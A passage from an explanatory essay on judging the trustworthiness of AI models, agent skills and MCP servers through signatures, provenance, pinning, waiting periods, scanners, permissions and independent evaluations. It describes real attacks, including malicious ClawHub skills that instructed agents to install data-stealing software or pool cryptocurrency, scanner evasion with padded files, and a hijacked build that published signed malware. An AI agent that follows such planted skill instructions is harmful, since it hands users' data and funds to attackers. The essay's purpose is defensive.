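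A study of 200 models is affordable. Giving each model Sokhansanj's 50 requests would produce 10,000 answers, eight times as many as he collected on one rented machine. Researchers could draw models at random from several bands of popularity, from a few hundred downloads to tens of millions, and record each model's download count and exact version on the same day. They would need to compare models of similar age and purpose, since otherwise GPT-2 alone could make the top band look worse. They would also need several tests, because a model like GLM-5.2 can do well on one and badly on another. The tests should include harmless requests, so that a model that refuses everything doesn't appear safest.

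The researchers would also have to analyse uncensored models separately. Suppose ordinary models refuse 80% of harmful requests and uncensored ones refuse 20%, regardless of how popular they are. If uncensored models make up 5% of the obscure group and 20% of the moderately popular group, the average refusal rate is 77% in the first group and 68% in the second. More popular models would seem to behave worse, even though popularity made no difference within either type.

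A finding that popular models are safer could also mislead. As with leaderboard ranks, they might be safer only because of who made them, so the study should also compare models from the same developer. If the more popular ones were no safer, download counts would not help predict a model's safety once its developer was known.

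## Signals that are harder to fake

The attacker behind the fake Privacy Filter may have paid between $50 and $1,100 for first place on Hugging Face's trending list. An honest publisher could have bought the same position for the same price, so users could learn little about the publisher from it. A better signal would be much harder for an unsafe publisher to produce than for a safe one.

### Cost and relevance

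Michael Spence described this condition in *Job Market Signaling* in 1973. In his model, employers can't see how able applicants are, but able people find education easier than others do. If a degree is worth the effort only for able people, employers can infer ability from it, even if the course taught nothing useful.

The same reasoning applies to a publisher who wants users' trust. A signal separates safe publishers from unsafe ones when

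cost to a safe publisher < gain to a safe publisher

cost to an unsafe publisher > gain to an unsafe publisher

A signal that costs everyone the same can even be more common among malicious developers than honest ones. If it costs $500, a hobbyist who would gain $100 from a wider audience won't buy it, but a thief who would gain $20,000 from stolen cryptocurrency will.

A signal must also be relevant to the kind of safety the user cares about. An impostor would struggle to obtain a company's verified name, but the name doesn't show whether the company's chat model refuses to help with crimes. Users can also take precautions that help even when they have trusted the wrong publisher, such as staying on a specific version or limiting what it can access.

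### Verified publishers and signed models

A registry can verify publishers by making them prove that they control the website of the company they claim to be. Signing attaches a similar proof to the files. The publisher's software computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and signs the list of hashes. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, users can then check that the signature belongs to a known, trusted identity and that nobody has altered the model since it was signed.

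A signature is of little use unless the user knows who should have signed the file, because anyone can sign a file under their own name for free. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore includes the expected signer's identity. The attacker could have signed the fake Privacy Filter as Open-OSS, but would have needed access to OpenAI's signing identity to pass a check for OpenAI's signature.

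*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructed 12 attacks in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of npm or PyPI packages. It identified or inferred the publishing account for 21 of the malicious npm releases. All 21 came from accounts that had published the same package before, so a check for a familiar publisher would have passed every one.

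Signatures also stop applying when someone changes the files, even for a good reason. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) is about this problem in compressed models. Compression changes the numbers in a model, so the developer's signature on the original can't confirm that a stranger's compressed copy is faithful. The person who made the copy can sign it, but the user then has to trust that person too.

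Some model catalogues now have signing built in. NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle has adopted the same signing standard. There seems to be no figure for how many models on Hugging Face are signed. Programmers seldom sign their changes to source code. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found valid signatures on only 9.65% of 399,520 changes, after excluding those made by bots or through GitHub's website, which signs changes automatically.

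### Build provenance

Provenance covers how an artifact was built as well as who published it. When an automated service builds a package, it can issue a signed record, called an attestation, that names the source code and the build instructions. PyPI (2024) says its attestations link a file to a source repository, a workflow and even the exact commit (saved version of the code). If an attacker steals a password and uploads a file directly, the missing attestation would expose the attack, but only to users who know the package should have one.

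Estimates of uptake differ mainly because they cover different packages:

| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Solarin and colleagues | Packages on Crates.io, npm, PyPI and RubyGems with provenance for their latest release | 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry |
| PyPI | Files uploaded in 2025 through trusted publishing | over 20% |
| Santos-Grueiro | Randomly drawn npm packages with regular releases | 25.9% |
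| Santos-Grueiro | Popular npm packages with regular releases | 51.4% |

*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest figures, which include packages that nobody has updated for years. PyPI (2025) counts the use of trusted publishing, which lets a registered build service upload files without a long-lived password. Kraishan reports that signing and provenance are largely absent from the official MCP registry.

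The attack of 11 May 2026, which also reached Mistral's package, showed how provenance can fail. According to SLSA (2026), an industry project that sets security levels for build systems, the attack started with TanStack, a group of popular JavaScript packages. The attacker proposed a change to the source code, and a badly configured workflow ran the attacker's code with the project's privileges. That code planted files in a cache. When the release workflow later loaded them, the malicious code took a login token from the computer's memory and used it to publish 84 malicious package files.

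All 84 carried valid attestations that named the correct source repository and workflow, but the attacker controlled the build they recorded. The SLSA project argues that a system meeting its Level 3 would have stopped the attack by isolating builds from one another and from the signing credentials, whereas npm's built-in provenance meets only Level 2. The project has an interest in defending its framework, but the missing isolation was a specific, fixable fault. Users could also have noticed that both release runs had ended in failure, although standard tools don't check for that.

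The package manager pnpm has an optional rule that blocks a release if its provenance evidence is weaker than that of an earlier release. Santos-Grueiro found that the rule would have caught 17 of 41 malicious releases. The attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past it with the access they already had, usually by adding provenance from their own repositories. The rule checks that provenance exists, but not that it names the right project.

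The rule also blocked some legitimate releases. It stopped pnpm from installing the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, and a single release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of these failures. That release fixed a security flaw, but a maintainer had published it by hand without provenance, so a user who followed the rule strictly would not have installed the fix.

Rebuilding a package from its source is a stronger test, because a file tampered with during the build should not match a clean copy. A match is therefore good evidence that nobody tampered with the build. Solarin and colleagues tried this with 34,005 packages, using only public information. They completed a rebuild for 50.9% of npm packages without provenance, and 52.9% of those rebuilds matched the published package, so about 27% passed overall. On Crates.io, the Rust registry, about 65% passed. Popular packages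 were hardly more likely to pass than others. Most failures had innocent causes, such as missing records of which tools the developer had used, so a failed rebuild is only weak evidence of tampering.

A perfect match between a package and a copy rebuilt from its published source code shows only that the package came from that code. If the publisher put a malicious line in the source, the rebuilt copy will contain it too.

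### Pinning a version and reading the changes

Pinning means always installing one exact version, ideally identified by its hash, instead of the newest. This prevents a later malicious release from installing automatically. Pinning protected users of LiteLLM's official Docker image in March 2026.

Pinning one file isn't enough if that file fetches others. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep, in which a harmless skill script requested another package without specifying a version. That package could be harmless or not even exist at the time of review, so a reviewer could read every line of the skill without finding malware. The attacker could publish a malicious version later, and the script would install it the next time it ran. Pinning the other package too would have prevented this.

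A user can't pin code that runs on someone else's computer. About 36% of the version records in Kraishan's census listed a remote address for the server. A user's software can save that address and warn if it changes, as Kraishan recommends, but the operator can still change the program behind it. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so to notice silent changes to them, users have to save a copy and compare it with later versions.

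Reading only the changes in a new version takes much less time than reading the whole program. A careful reader would probably have questioned the single line that made postmark-mcp malicious, though few people read changes this closely. An attacker who expects people to read the changes has to disguise the malicious code as useful code, which takes more skill than running a script to inflate downloads.

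A user who never moves the pin also never gets security fixes. The safer practice is to update regularly, but only after deciding to.

### Waiting before installing

A waiting period gives other people time to find malware in a new release. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction, malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41 releases, and a seven-day wait 40. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*, cites a similar review by William Woodruff, in which eight of ten attacks lasted less than a week. These figures probably make waiting look somewhat better than it is, because both reviews cover attacks that somebody discovered.

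Waiting works only if someone is looking for malware and the registry acts on what they find. Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* reports that an outside researcher detected the TanStack attack within 20 to 26 minutes. But the malicious skill omnicogg was still available on ClawHub in mid-May 2026, about two months after JFrog exposed it, so waiting a week would not have kept it out.

To beat a seven-day wait, an attacker has to keep the malware unnoticed for that long, for example by making it do nothing at first. This makes attacks harder, while delaying an honest publisher by only a few days. But the wait doesn't protect against exploitable weaknesses, which can remain in published packages far longer than any waiting period, as Datadog's *Dependency cooldowns* points out. It can also delay the fix for a known weakness, so users need a way to make exceptions for urgent updates.

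In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson objects that people who wait to install new releases let others take the risk for them. This criticism is fair when victims find the malware, as with LiteLLM in March, when a crashed computer led to the discovery. If everyone waited a week, some attacks would go unnoticed for a week longer. But researchers and automated scanners can examine a release while everyone else waits, without depending on it themselves. Waiting therefore works best when a registry or its users also pay for this early inspection.

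*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) covers 1,462 popular projects that used GitHub's automatic update tool. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them (9.2%) had set a waiting period, most often seven days, and none had abandoned it entirely. Many had added it after a security tool warned them that it was missing, which suggests that uptake depends a lot on prompts and defaults. Some package managers now offer a waiting period too, including pnpm and Yarn, which added theirs in September 2025 (Willison, 2026). Since version 11, pnpm has waited one day by default, but it still installs a newer release when no older one fits, unless users choose a stricter setting.

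### File formats that cannot run code

Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions that the computer runs when it loads the file. An attacker can hide malware among those instructions. The SafeTensors format stores only the model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so the file contains nothing to execute. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* reports that Hugging Face has offered SafeTensors to the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees a widely used machine-learning library.

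An attacker can't fake this protection by renaming a pickle file, because a program that accepts only SafeTensors will fail to load it. This makes the format an unusually reliable check, but it covers only the model file. The fake Privacy Filter came with instructions to run a separate script, so the format of its model file offered no protection. Some models also come with their own Python code, which Hugging Face's Transformers library runs if the user turns on the trust_remote_code option. A user who chose SafeTensors to avoid running a stranger's code should leave that option off.

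The format also doesn't affect how the model behaves. The model in the earlier example, which would write ransomware for anyone who asked, came as a file that held only numbers.

### Scanner results and security scores

A clean scan is evidence of safety only to the extent that the scanner would have flagged a bad artifact. Its likelihood ratio is

share of safe artifacts that pass / share of unsafe artifacts that pass

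Suppose a scanner catches 80% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. A harmless skill is then 4.75 times as likely to pass as a malicious one (0.95 / 0.20), so a clean result is useful evidence of safety. But if attackers can run the same scanner before publishing, they can rewrite a skill until it passes. If this reduces the detection rate to 10%, the ratio falls to about 1.06 (0.95 / 0.90), and a clean result is almost worthless as evidence. The scanner's published detection rate may still be 80% if its makers measured it on old malware.

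In 2026, Unit 42 found five malicious skills on ClawHub that show several ways to get past a scanner. ClawHub had already introduced two scanners by then, VirusTotal and its own ClawScan.

- Two skills posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView and told the agent to follow setup instructions on another website. Those instructions installed a program that steals data from Macs. ClawHub gave one of the skills a pass and the other no verdict, although the trick was the same one that hundreds of skills had used months earlier.
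- Omnicogg's publisher put the malicious command at the start of a file and added 22 megabytes of filler, because many scanners skip very large files.
- Money-radar offered financial advice but directed users to links that earned its publisher a commission. It fetched the links from the publisher's website each time it ran, so the publisher could change the recommendations at any time without changing the skill.
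- Letssendit got agents to pool cryptocurrency for a token launch in which the skill's operator bought first, at the lowest price.

A malware scanner could have caught the first three, but the last two worked without conventional malware, as long as an agent followed their instructions. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them, and in June it announced that NVIDIA would help screen skills. Unit 42's parent company sells competing protection, but these examples are still good reason to treat "too large to scan" and "no verdict" as failures.

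False alarms also matter, since people learn to ignore a scanner that is usually wrong. In Kraishan's census, the share of scanner alerts that were correct ranged from 17% to 93%, depending on the type of flaw. Kraishan suggests blocking software automatically only for the types with the most reliable alerts, and having another program check the other alerts before a person sees them.

Other tools score how a project is run instead of scanning what it produces. OpenSSF's Scorecard gives GitHub projects up to 10 points for practices such as reviewing code and pinning dependencies. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) compared these scores with the number of reported vulnerabilities in about 2,400 npm and PyPI packages. Each additional point was associated with about 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities, though the score explained only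 4% of the variation.

Better practices are unlikely to have caused the extra vulnerabilities. The packages averaged 72 million downloads over a year, and well-run, popular projects probably get more attention from people who look for flaws. Every package in the study also had at least one reported vulnerability, so the data can't show whether good practices help a package avoid having any. The study doesn't support Scorecard, but these limits make it only weak evidence against it.

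Several of the practices are also easy to imitate. In the version that Zahan and colleagues describe, a project passed the security-policy check if it had a file called SECURITY.md. It could get credit for code review if one account wrote a change and another accepted it, so an attacker with two accounts could review their own malware.

### Limited permissions

A calendar tool that can only read one calendar can't delete files or empty a cryptocurrency wallet, no matter who wrote it. Limiting permissions reduces the damage from malicious code, exploitable weaknesses and an agent's own mistakes, even if the user doesn't know which is most likely.

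Asking for few permissions can also be a costly signal in Spence's sense, if the system enforces the limits. An honest publisher of a calendar tool gives up nothing by asking only for the calendar, while a thief who does the same gives up the passwords and files that made the attack worthwhile. If the system doesn't enforce the limits, a thief can ask only for the calendar and still take the passwords and files.

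Unit 42 found that an installed OpenClaw skill could act with all of the agent's authority. A user can limit what a skill can reach by running the agent on a separate machine, with its own accounts and only the files it needs. Unit 42 recommends comparing the outside addresses a skill contacts with those in its documentation.

Limits help least when an attack uses access that the tool needs. The postmark-mcp server needed to send email to do its job, and it stole messages by adding one more recipient. Blocking unfamiliar internet addresses might not have stopped it, but allowing only approved recipients would have.

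Passwords and access keys need particular care with remote servers, because the operator may be able to keep them. In Kraishan's census, 2.09% of remote servers either gave themselves overly broad access or passed a user's credentials on to another service, compared with 1.25% of local ones, though both figures include false alarms. A user can limit the harm by creating a separate key for each server, with narrow permissions and an early expiry date.

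### Independent evaluations of an exact version

None of the checks so far shows whether a model refuses harmful requests or resists hijacking. An evaluation can test both directly, as CAISI's did for DeepSeek's R1-0528. To help someone choose a model, an evaluation report should give the model's hash or exact version, the date, the tests and results, and who paid for the work. Without the version, a developer or a copycat could claim a good result for a different model, as happened with Llama 4 Maverick's rank on Arena.

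To fake a good evaluation result, a publisher has to deceive the evaluator, corrupt the evaluator or prepare the model for the tests, which is harder when some of the questions are secret. All of these take more effort than buying downloads. If the publisher controls which results appear, it is easier to pay for several evaluations and release only the best. An unsafe model with a 20% chance of passing any one evaluation has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, chance of passing at least one of five independent evaluations. Evaluators can prevent selective release by announcing each evaluation before it starts and publishing the result whatever it is.

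A passing test result also goes out of date, because fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals and a company that runs a model on its own computers can change the model without changing its name. A model can do well on one test and badly on another, as GLM-5.2 did. A user should therefore look for a test that resembles their intended use and repeat at least a small part of it on the version they will run.

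### Repairing the counts

Registries could also make popularity harder to fake, most simply by counting each logged-in user at most once per artifact. In the earlier example, this would reduce the six programmers' 4,400 monthly downloads to at most six. Registries would have to apply the rule to every route that raises the count, since ClawHub's checks failed when its developers left a second route unprotected. They could still allow anonymous downloads, which protect users' privacy, and show them separately.

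Logins alone don't stop Sybil accounts, so the registry would also need to discount accounts that seem to act together. It could give each account a weight between 0 and 1, based on its age and history, and let each suspicious group add no more than one to the total:

adjusted count = sum over all groups of the smaller of 1 and the group's total weight

An account with no suspicious links forms its own group. Of the 667 accounts that liked the fake Privacy Filter, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns. If the registry treated each pattern as a group, the adjusted count would be at most 12. Names alone are too crude for grouping accounts, but a registry can also see when accounts were created and which internet addresses they use.

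This would make faking much more expensive. A hundred GitHub stars cost as little as $8, while a hundred established accounts at the top price of $5,000 each would cost $500,000. Patient attackers could pay far less by creating accounts and letting them age. The discount would also affect some real people, such as the 60 students who starred their teacher's project. That error is tolerable in a figure meant to show independent trust, as long as nobody loses an account over it.

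A registry might give more weight to people who sign their code. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found that 0.37% of signers had an identity graded below "good", compared with 5.11% of all identities in its data. But people who sign today tend to be unusually careful about security. If signing made an account's downloads count for more, fakers would start signing too, and the difference would shrink.

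The most informative change would be to give extra weight to adopters who name themselves and say what they tested. For example, a hospital's security team might report that it ran version 2.3.1 of a server for a week, recorded its network traffic and found no unexpected connections. Readers could then judge whether the test was relevant and independent of other tests. A team that vouched for malware would also damage its reputation, a risk that anonymous downloaders don't face. A similar system already exists for Rust packages. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) mentions cargo-vet, a dependency-auditing tool that lets projects share records of the versions their reviewers have checked.

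Organisations should also be able to report rejections, because ordinary counts mislead partly by leaving them out. Some companies will stay silent so that attackers don't learn what software they run. The registry would also have to confirm that the named organisations exist and made the reports, or attackers would submit fake ones.

### Choosing between two MCP servers

Suppose a company wants its AI agent to read appointments from a calendar service called Northcal. It finds two MCP servers. QuickCal has 40,000 downloads a month, no signature and a publisher nobody at the company knows. Northcal Connect has 150 downloads and a signature. As in the earlier example, 1% of the servers on the registry are malicious, so each starts with 99 to 1 odds of being free of malicious code. The figures below are also assumptions, chosen to show how much each check can matter.

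| After this check | Odds that QuickCal is not malicious | Odds that Northcal Connect is not malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 99 to 1 | 99 to 1 |
| Download count | 99 to 1 | 99 to 1 |
| Signature matches the service's own documentation | 70 to 1 | 9,900 to 1 |
| Clean malware scan | 132 to 1 | 18,800 to 1 |

**Downloads.** In the earlier example, a place on the popular list had a likelihood ratio of 0.04 when attackers often bought places and 20 when they rarely could. The company doesn't know which case is closer to the truth here, so it doesn't adjust its odds.

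**Signature.** The company checks Northcal's documentation, which names the signer of Northcal Connect as Northcal's official account. Suppose 30% of harmless servers would pass this check but only 0.3% of malicious ones would, because an attacker would first have to break into the service's systems. The likelihood ratio is 0.30 / 0.003 = 100. QuickCal fails the check, but so do most harmless servers, so its odds of being harmless fall by only about 30% (0.70 / 0.997 ≈ 0.70).

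**Scans.** A malware scanner that catches half of malicious servers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones finds nothing in either server. This multiplies the odds that each is harmless by 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9. A second scanner, which looks for exploitable weaknesses, flags Northcal Connect because it accepts network connections without proper access checks. In Kraishan's census, 71% of such warnings were correct. The signature has no bearing on exploitable weaknesses, so QuickCal now looks better in that respect. The company can ask Northcal to fix the problem and block outside connections to the server until it does.

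**Version and waiting period.** QuickCal's latest release came out yesterday, so the company would install the previous one, which is three weeks old. Northcal Connect's latest release is two months old, but it has so few users that the lack of complaints is weaker evidence of safety. The company pins the version of whichever server it chooses. Northcal Connect's build provenance also shows which source code to read when the next version comes out.

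**Permissions.** Suppose a malicious server would cost the company $200,000 if it had full access to the company's accounts, but $10,000 if it could only read a single calendar. At odds of 132 to 1 against QuickCal being malicious, restricting it to the calendar would cut the expected loss from about $1,500 to about $75, without the company having to learn anything about the publisher.

Neither server contains a language model, so safety in the third sense depends on the model behind the company's agent. An evaluation of that model would apply equally to both servers.

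The company should choose Northcal Connect, provided it can deal with the network problem. If a stranger had signed Northcal Connect, it would have failed the same check as QuickCal, and the odds that each was harmless would be 132 to 1. Real adoption could raise QuickCal's odds. If the exact version being considered had passed independent tests at two companies, and harmless servers were ten times as likely as malicious ones to pass each test, its odds would rise to about 13,200 to 1.

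### Do these signals favour large publishers?

Large companies have an advantage with some of these signals because they have well-known names, money for evaluations, and staff to run secure build systems. Popular npm packages were about twice as likely to have provenance as randomly chosen ones. If registries hid everything without a signature or an outside evaluation, they would hide many good tools made by individuals.

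But much of the protection costs small publishers little or nothing. According to Sigstore, PyPI projects produce attestations by default if they use trusted publishing and the standard GitHub build tool. More than 50,000 PyPI projects were using trusted publishing by the end of 2025, far more than there are large software companies. Saving a model as SafeTensors is also free, and users can pin versions, wait before installing new releases and limit permissions for any artifact, regardless of who published it.

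The penalty for lacking a signal should also be small while few honest publishers have it. In the example, failing the signature check reduced QuickCal's odds by only 30%. The penalty should grow as signing becomes normal, so registries need to make signing easy before they expect it. They also have to allow for volunteers who sometimes publish a fix by hand, as the maintainer of semver did.

Independent evaluation is harder to make fair, because somebody has to pay for it. Registries or public funders could pay to evaluate a random sample of small publishers' artifacts, along with those that would do the most harm if they failed. Popularity is also unfair, because it favours publishers who are already ahead. A new publisher can produce a signed build with narrow permissions on the first day, but is very unlikely to get 40,000 downloads that quickly without faking them.
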